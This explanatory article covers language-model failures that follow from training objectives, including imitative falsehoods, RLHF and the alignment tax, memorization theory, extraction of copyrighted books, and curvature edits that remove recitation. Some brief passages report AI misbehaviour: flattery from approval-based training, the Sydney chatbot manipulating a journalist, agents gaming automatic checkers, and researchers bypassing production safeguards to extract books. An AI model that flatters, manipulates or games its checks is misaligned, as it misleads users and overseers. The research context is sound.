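# AI failures that follow from the training objective, and what it costs to fix them

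## How can a model fail by doing exactly what it was trained to do?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. This score is the training objective, and it can be a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. Some bad answers improve the score. A model can repeat a superstition because many people have written it down, or agree with a mistaken customer because the people who graded its answers liked agreement. These are called objective-level failures. They come from meeting the objective well, so better training on the same objective does not remove them.

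Fixing these failures some other way may make the model less useful, and researchers disagree about how much and why. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the two main objectives measure.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model takes in the start of a passage and puts a probability on every token that might follow. The training program looks up the token that did follow and charges minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model gave that token 50%, the charge is 0.69 in natural logarithms; if it gave 1%, the charge is 4.6. The average charge is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it for whole texts, in effect as follows:

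loss = average, over texts x from the training distribution, of −log q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Its value is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

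Training a model to low loss also makes it calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. If a model's 30% predictions came true 40% of the time, raising them slightly would lower the loss, so training would not be finished. Kalai and colleagues multiply every probability above a threshold by a common factor, renormalise, and show that the model's miscalibration at that threshold equals the slope of the loss as the factor changes, which is zero at a minimum. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, though, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible texts passes the same test.

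### Training on human approval

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. Its loss is

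loss = average, over pairs of answers, of −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred: a difference of 0 becomes 50%, a difference of 2 becomes 88%. A reward model is thus an estimator of what people prefer, much as a language model is an estimator of what people write. In the last step the training program adjusts the language model to maximise

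average of r(prompt, answer) − β log( new(answer) / old(answer) )

where "new" and "old" are the probabilities of the answer under the current model and under the model as it stood before this step. The second term, known as the KL penalty, charges for drift away from the starting point, and β sets how heavily. Without it the model tends to drift towards answers that score well through quirks of the reward model.

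The estimate is noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had not been trained on. But even a flawless reward model would only predict approval, so if graders prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs, the highest-scoring answers will confirm those beliefs. Lambert's lecture on this kind of training, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model keeps scoring well on new examples while users like it less, because the score no longer reflects what they want.

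### Where unwanted outputs come from

In some cases, the training objective favors the unwanted output over any other. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model they tried replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

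We would expect this pattern if the false answers come from learning the text well. But Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones might be hard for large models for some unrelated reason. The control questions are evidence against that explanation, because larger models did better on them even though they had the same syntax and differed only in not probing a misconception. These models are old now, but a later comparison also supports the first explanation. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so changing the objective improved truthfulness when increasing the model's size had not.

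A model can also fail because its training data are finite. Kalai and colleagues point out that with unlimited error-free text, a model could match the distribution exactly and would then state no falsehoods. In real training data, however, a private person's birthday may appear in a single obituary or nowhere, and no pattern in the rest of the data predicts it. A model that puts calibrated probabilities on the possible dates will therefore often produce a wrong one. Even the best model that can be learned from finite data will invent some facts and, for related reasons, memorize some text. A model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then no longer be predicting text. More data on a given fact would help with that fact, but optimising harder on the same data would not, so these count as objective-level failures.

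Everything else is an ordinary defect, such as a bug, an optimiser that stopped too early, an architecture that represents the task badly, or a rule extended to the wrong cases. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The right answer is 152,643, and nothing in the objective favoured the wrong one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, partly because it receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts correctly. Better training or a better design removes defects like these without worsening the model's score on the objective.

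### A myth in 30% of the texts

Suppose that 30% of the texts answering some question repeat a myth and 70% give the truth. Let q be the probability that the model puts on the myth. Its loss on this question is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The derivative, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.3, where the loss is 0.61. A model that draws its answers from these probabilities repeats the myth three times in ten, even though nothing is wrong with its training. If a developer forces q down to 0.05, the loss rises by about 50%, to about 0.93.

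The model is now worse by the training objective but better for anyone who asks the question, because it repeats the myth in only one answer in twenty. A model with q = 0.69, which repeats the myth more than two times in three, has the same loss of 0.93, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a change has made the answers better or much worse.

The extra 0.32 of loss in this example measures distance from what people write. People also use loss as a stand-in for capability, with some reason, because the two improve together over much of training. But only a test of a specific skill, such as arithmetic or explaining what believers in the myth think, can show whether the model has lost that skill. It might have, because a crude method of lowering q could easily disturb related knowledge.

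In practice, too, a model's answers can improve while its loss gets worse. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the contractors' example answers, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data. They still trained for sixteen passes, because the extra training raised human ratings of the answers.

### The "alignment tax"

In early RLHF work, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained the concern that developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. Mixing pretraining updates into RLHF removed most of the decline and worked better than increasing the KL penalty, but the model still trailed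 GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Results since then have varied with the size of the model and the method. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found severe losses in small models and gains in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the average on multiple-choice exam questions at 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, though some individual scores changed more. A chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the SAT writing section fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax grew as the reward rose, and averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained the same models further in mathematics in two ways. Imitating worked solutions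 cut scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them roughly unchanged.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. They trace part of it to interference, in which an update meant to make the model safer also moves parameters along directions that other skills depend on. Removing the overlapping part of each update improved the balance between safety and general ability. They also attribute the tax to other causes, including poor data, badly calibrated refusals and overly sensitive benchmarks.

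*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the loss of usefulness. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 average or with the gains in Anthropic's larger models. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without presuming a loss, and this seems the better interpretation.

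### A fault for each objective

Developers now train models on more than text and human approval. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, proposes that each objective produces its own recognisable kind of fault. A model trained to imitate text picks up the vices in that text. The post's example is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Training on human approval produces flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards, while the offline tests looked good.

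The other two objectives replace the human grader. One uses an automatic checker, such as a suite of software tests, and rewards anything that passes, no matter how. The post classes the incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as this kind of failure. The other uses a second language model as judge and rewards whatever convinces it, so the post predicts that models will use trickery on tasks too hard for the judge to follow.

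The scheme is a rule of thumb, as its author says. A reader objected that imitation does not explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other models of its time. That seems right, because the objective suggests which faults to look for but not how severe they will be. Another reader attributed the reward-based faults to badly specified rewards and the pretraining faults to wrong generalisation. The myth example is evidence against the second attribution, since a model with q = 0.3 has generalised correctly from what it read.

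The most practical objection in the thread was that faults from pretraining are the least worrying because the developer can, at least in principle, change the data. This works for the myth. If the developer removes myth-repeating texts until they make up 5% of the answers, q = 0.05 becomes the optimum, with a loss of 0.20. The same probabilities had a loss of 0.93 on the old collection. There is also some evidence that changing the data works at scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining mix improved models' alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

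Errors about one-off facts are harder to fix. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing the errors from a training corpus and adding plenty of "I don't know" would not prevent most fabrication. Even in a clean corpus, a stranger's birthday can't be predicted from the rest of the text.

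## Why does accurate prediction sometimes require memorization?

A model can get that birthday right only by memorizing it from the one obituary. Memorization is often distrusted in machine learning because a program that stores its examples, including their errors, may have found no pattern that applies to new ones. Yet image classifiers commonly fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, while labelling only 50 to 80% of new images correctly. To explain this, Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a program that doesn't memorize will make more errors on new cases than one that does.

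### Useful rarities and useless ones

A collection of bird photographs might include a few common kinds of scene, such as pigeons on pavements, and many rare ones, such as a heron seen from behind in fog. Feldman calls each kind a subpopulation. Each rare kind accounts for few of the photographs, but together the rare kinds make up a good part of the collection. Statisticians call such data long-tailed.

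A training set of n photographs will contain some kinds of image exactly once. Suppose only one photograph shows a heron in fog, and nothing in the others reveals its label. The model must either store the label or guess. Storing it helps if foggy herons make up about one in n of all photographs, because more will appear later, but not if this one was an oddity that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the model can only keep the useful labels by storing the useless ones too.

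Feldman turns this into a formula. Let α be a kind's share of all cases. The probability that it appears exactly once in n examples is nα(1 − α)^(n−1). He assumes that the frequencies come from a known list but that nobody knows which kind has which frequency. A kind that has appeared once then has an expected share of

τ₁ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) ÷ average of α(1 − α)^(n−1)

Both averages run over the possible frequencies. The denominator weights each α by its chance of producing a singleton (the factor n cancels), and the numerator multiplies by α once more. A model that mislabels a singleton will also mislabel future cases of the same kind, and on average these make up τ₁ of the total. Hence the bound:

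expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons mislabelled

The lowest achievable error is the error the best possible learner would make with the same training data. It is above zero because some kinds never appeared in training. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appeared two, three or more times.

The error added by not memorizing depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, the only examples of their kind, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common labels, ignoring the singletons adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15%. If every kind were either very common or vanishingly rare, with no frequencies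 near 1/n, there might still be many singletons, but ignoring them would add almost nothing to the error.

The same argument applies when some labels are wrong. Fitting a singleton's label is the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, though not fitting it loses less accuracy when the margin is smaller. A network tuned for accuracy will therefore fit many mislabelled singletons too. But fitting a mislabelled example that has many correctly labelled neighbours can do harm.

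### A case with 10,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 10,000 correctly labeled examples, including 2,000 singletons that each represent, on average, 1/10,000 of future cases. Suppose also that there are two equally likely labels and that the other 8,000 examples give no clue to the singletons' labels.

Together the singleton kinds make up 2,000 × 1/10,000, or 20%, of future cases. A model that has memorized the singletons labels these cases correctly, while one that hasn't must guess and gets half of them wrong, so its error is 10 percentage points higher. With ten equally likely labels, the difference would be 18 points.

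The average of 1/10,000 may hide large differences. Perhaps 1,000 of the singletons come from kinds that each make up 2/10,000 of future cases, and the other 1,000 come from kinds that will practically never recur. A developer who could tell the two groups apart could memorize only the first and lose nothing. But the groups can't be told apart from the data, and dropping half the singletons at random loses about 500 of the useful ones, which lowers accuracy by 5 points.

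The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each singleton stood for one case in a million, the penalty for guessing on all 2,000 would be only 0.1 points. If a general rule predicted 90% of the singletons' labels, the original 10-point penalty would fall to 2.

### Removing the memorized examples

Nobody can observe the true frequencies in a real dataset, so the theory must be tested indirectly. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) defined the memorization of an example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so they instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not. The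 difference in accuracy on the example itself estimates its memorization, and the difference on a test image estimates the example's influence on that image.

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" used 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest but in the direction Feldman predicted, even though the memorized set included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures.

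The theory also predicts that many memorized examples will each help with only a few similar cases. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image.

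Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some loss was inevitable because Feldman and Zhang had chosen these training images for their effect on the same test set. The pairs with the highest influence were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which are accidents of data collection. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed different pictures of visibly similar things.

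Other evidence is more ambiguous. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a model during training. Feldman cites networks that classified photographs of house numbers with 82.7% accuracy with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. The method also adds noise to training, so lost memorization may not explain the whole gap. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that some techniques reduce a network's ability to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't need memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly. If so, the techniques had not stopped the memorization that his theory is about.

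### Storing whole examples

A page of text contains far more information than its label, which is only a few bits. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which an accurate model has to store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each example is a string of d bits, and the label is the cluster it belongs to. Each cluster has a small set of positions with fixed values, and the other bits are set by coin flips. A model that sees many examples from a cluster can easily tell which positions never change and ignore the rest. If it sees only one example, it cannot tell which positions are fixed, so it has to keep most of the string, including the random bits, to recognise the next member. Brown and colleagues prove that any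 learning algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy on this task must store a constant fraction of all the bits in its training set.

Another task is closer to text prediction. Each cluster has a random reference string, and a training example is the beginning of that string up to a random point. The task is to predict the next bit. A new case may stop anywhere, so any bit in the training example could be the answer. For a single example without noise, a learner whose error is within ε of the best must retain at least a fraction 1 − h(2ε) of the example's average length, where h is the binary entropy function. When ε is one percentage point, this fraction is 86%.

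These statements describe how much information the parameters contain, but don't guarantee that anyone can extract it. In experiments on synthetic clusters, Brown and colleagues recovered on average over 97% of the bits of singletons from trained classifiers. They point out that their proofs treat clusters as independent, which is a big simplification for language. Two rare documents share grammar and much general knowledge, so a model can predict a good part of one from the other.

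The theorem also applies only when examples are scarce. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how fast the need to memorize falls as examples accumulate. The data processing inequality is the basic result in information theory that processing data can't add information about where they came from. All of a model's information about a future case comes from its training examples. For many tasks a stronger version of the inequality holds, in which at most a small fraction ρ of the model's information about its training set is also information about a new case. Accurate prediction requires on the order of one bit of information about the new case, so the model must contain on the order of 1/ρ bits about its training set. Excess memorization, as they define it, is the part of this information that doesn't concern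 the general pattern.

When the clusters are bell-shaped clouds of points with d coordinates, the excess memorization is at least on the order of d/n bits, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. With 10,000 coordinates, and ignoring constant factors, the excess is 10,000 bits when the cluster has one example and 1,000 bits when it has ten. In Brown and colleagues' coin-flip task, the excess falls much faster, as d/4ⁿ, to about 10 bits after five examples. Simple algorithms come close to these limits. For such tasks, more data is the only way to memorize less without losing accuracy.

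Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many problems of this sort. A language model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens, and its internal representation places similar contexts close together in clusters, many of them rare. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the clusters in a language model have the shapes the theorems assume.

Memorizing rare examples may help more than Feldman's original count suggests, because a model can combine them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove this for linear models and test it on small neural networks. The networks had to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Ten unusual characters each appeared once in training, and the test combined two of them in pairs that had not appeared in training. Networks that had memorized their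 training data had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. A strong penalty on large parameters prevented memorization and raised the test loss to between 0.64 and 2.87, although the training loss stayed below 0.06.

The network's design mattered more than memorization. A network that mixed the three images together from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 either way. A penalty that strong may also limit more than memorization. Zhou and colleagues note that memorizing mislabelled items can make combinations worse.

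### How much text models recite

Language models contain long passages of their training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download for memorized text from 200 books. For overlapping passages of 50 tokens, about 38 words, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the passage exactly, and counted the passage as extracted if this was at least 0.1%. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

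Most models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorized far more of some books than others. Extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically all of *1984*, and the researchers got the model to generate the whole of *Harry Potter* almost word for word. The model had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. The table gives Cooper and colleagues' figures for how much of each book is in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

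| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Larger models generally recite more, and newer versions of Llama recite more than older ones of similar size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses recall of well-known texts to estimate a model's size.

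Checking only for exact matches misses some of the training text a model can recite. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

Commercial models' safeguards against reciting memorized text work unevenly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards only for Claude and GPT-4.1.

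Claude also produced nearly all of three other books, two of them out of copyright. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less of the text. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Developers have since replaced all four models.

### Does the theory explain recited books?

Feldman's argument explains some of what a language model memorizes. If the preceding text is the example and the next token is the label, a birthday that appears in only one obituary is a singleton in Feldman's sense. The same scarcity leads models to invent facts. Reciting a novel, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of correct tokens in a row, and memorizing them improves prediction only if the same sentences appear again. Sentences that have appeared once in an obscure novel seldom do, so τ₁ for them is tiny and forgetting them barely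 worsens prediction. *Sandman Slim* fits this account, since even the largest models recite very little of it.

Much of the text that models recite is common. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only passages they could extract were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that appear on many websites. The books that models had memorized most fully were often very popular.

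Feldman's definition doesn't capture this kind of memorization. If 1,000 web pages carry the same quotation, removing one barely affects the model's ability to reproduce it, so each copy has a memorization score near zero even though the model recites the quotation perfectly.

A simpler explanation is that memorizing repeated text lowers the training loss. Suppose a 50-token quotation always continues in the same way. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 30% has a loss of 1.2 per token, or 60 for the whole quotation. If it memorizes the quotation and gives each token 99%, the total falls to 0.5. The loss falls by that much for every copy, so memorizing a quotation with 1,000 copies helps 1,000 times as much as memorizing a similar sentence that appears once. When the text is private or under copyright, this is still a failure caused by the training objective. It happens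 because the model is trained to match what people write, which is also why it reproduces the myth in 30% of the texts, and not because it has too few examples. Often memorization isn't a failure, because people want a model to know the Bible and famous speeches.

There is also direct evidence that a good model doesn't need to memorize a whole novel. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of about the same size. They attribute such differences to training choices, including whether developers remove duplicate texts. DeepSeek and Qwen may not have trained on the complete book, which could also explain the difference. Still, if accurate prediction required a model to store *The Alchemist*, we would expect models of similar size to contain similar amounts of it.

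A model can also store a text without reproducing it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reserves "memorization" for what happens in training and "regurgitation" for a near-exact copy in the output, which depends on the design of the whole system. The theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues set a minimum on how much a model must store, but not on how much it must output. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped reciting *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, though its parameters may contain more of the book.

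## What does a model lose when memorized text is removed from it?

A developer has to change a model's parameters to remove memorized text, usually without a full list of what the model has memorized. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that doesn't need such a list. The edit stopped a language model with 7 billion parameters from reciting nearly all the training passages tested. The model still reasoned about as well as before, but its scores fell by about a third on arithmetic tests and about a fifth on questions of fact.

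### Sharp and flat directions

A trained model is near a low point of its loss, so changing its parameters in almost any direction makes the loss rise. Curvature measures how fast it rises. A small step of size t in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½ht². A direction is called sharp if h is large and flat if h is small.

Merullo and colleagues remove directions that are flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. For a single memorized passage, a few directions are very sharp, because the model reproduces the exact words only while certain parameters keep nearly the same values. But each memorized passage has its own sharp directions, so their curvature mostly disappears in the average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for the other 9,999 in a sample, while another direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The averages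 are 0.01 and 1. Directions that support grammar or reasoning matter to many texts, so their average curvature stays higher and the edit keeps them.

Nobody can compute the curvature for every pair of 7 billion parameters. The edit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time and needs two sets of statistics, here from about 20 million tokens. One describes the common patterns in the matrix's inputs. The other describes patterns in the gradients at its outputs, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each output. Call the input patterns v_j, with strengths μ_j, and the output patterns u_i, with strengths λ_i. Any weight matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

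W = sum over all i and j of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λ_i μ_j

Each component carries a signal from one input pattern to one output pattern, and C_ij is its size. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they make up 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. In each layer, they changed two of the three matrices in the MLP block, the part that processes each token separately. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold by testing options on about 500 passages they knew the model had memorized. Tuning the edit therefore required a short list of memorized texts, although the edit itself doesn't use one.

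### How much recitation the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, the first 64 tokens of memorized training passages and counted how often it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of 512 famous quotations. None of the methods had used these quotations.

For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual parameters to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of texts to forget and stays low on other text. They also tried using singular value decomposition (SVD) to drop the smallest components of the weight matrices, a method that doesn't use curvature or data.

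| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so the rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means the loss went up by 0.18. BalancedSubnet removed the kind of passage it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. After that edit, the model often responded to memorized prompts with nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times. After the curvature edit, the model usually still produced readable text. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it placed Privet Drive in London and then returned to the book's wording.

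SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit, which weakens the case that curvature is what matters for text. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test directly, that the largest components of a weight matrix may line up with the most common input patterns, in which case both methods would remove much the same things.

### The sheep problem

The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. These ranges come from a selection of tests, and the model did worse on some others. On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of the original score.

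In one school math problem, the edited model made its mistake in the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly got 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Perhaps the original model had memorized common sums, and the edit removed them along with the memorized passages. But a model can also have a real method of adding that it seldom uses. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post by Goodfire, the company where Merullo works, describes such a method in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. A group of neurons in one layer adds two numbers by adding their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sum 6 + 8 has remainders 0, 4, 4 and 14, which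 together identify the answer. The same neurons compute which month comes six months after August. The researchers changed the model's answer to a different month by altering the neurons' output, but they had to push the values far outside their normal range.

If OLMo-2 has similar machinery, few ordinary texts would use it, so its average curvature would be low and the edit would damage it. Low curvature shows only that few texts depend on a component, which could store a copied paragraph or perform addition.

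The damage to factual knowledge follows the same pattern. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact. Accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the original. Feldman's argument implies that a model most needs to memorize these rare facts. Merullo and colleagues ranked the facts only roughly by frequency, using data from an earlier OLMo model, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact rank of any one kind of fact.

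BalancedSubnet did less damage to these skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 67.5%, the BalancedSubnet version 61.0% and the curvature-edited version 44.7%. But BalancedSubnet lost 18 points on both a test of adjective order and a test of sports knowledge, while the curvature edit lost four points on the first and one on the second. The two edited models had almost the same perplexity, and a developer who checked only that would have missed the losses in both arithmetic and adjective order.

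### An image classifier that improved

The same edit made an image classifier more accurate. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet after replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones, which it could fit only by memorizing them. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of the mislabelled images their wrong training label and 10.5% their true one. Afterwards the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD raised it only to 67.8%, so curvature did make a difference here. A classifier trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

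Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain such gains with a simple linear model. Its inputs have r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help to identify an example but have nothing to do with its label. Some of the n training labels are wrong. The fitted model uses the barcodes to reproduce some of these errors, and the barcodes then add random mistakes to its predictions for new cases. If one deletes the barcode weights after training, the expected squared error on new cases falls by

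variance of the label noise × d ÷ (n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, deleting the barcode features lowers the error by about 11% of the noise variance. If every label is right, the noise variance is zero and the deletion doesn't lower the error.

This calculation assumes that we know which features are barcodes. In an edit based on curvature, we have to guess which they are from how much each feature varies across the data. The barcodes have a variance of 1, and a useful feature is indistinguishable from them if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.32 in the example. Cutting the weak directions then removes useful information as well as noise. Bernstein and colleagues find that keeping everything works best when few labels are wrong, but a partial cut gives the lowest error when many are.

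A rare fact resembles a weak but useful feature. A model may store the name of the company's chief executive correctly, but the name comes up so rarely that on average it looks like noise. The edit helped the image classifier because much of what it removed was deliberately wrong, but much of what it removed from OLMo-2 was true. The edit can't distinguish correct memorized information from incorrect, for the same reason that Feldman's learner can't tell a useful singleton from a useless one.

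Bernstein and colleagues also tested the edit on small image classifiers, using exact curvature matrices for each layer instead of K-FAC. They added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to a standard set of photographs. When they kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no setting reduced accuracy on the noise images without also reducing it on the photographs.

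For real photographs with wrong labels, the result depended on which examples were used to measure curvature. Editing the whole network worked when curvature was measured only on correctly labelled examples, but the separation broke down when mislabelled ones were included. This is a problem for a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong. These experiments support the general idea behind the edit, but the networks were small and none had learned ordinary text.

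### Stories and random strings

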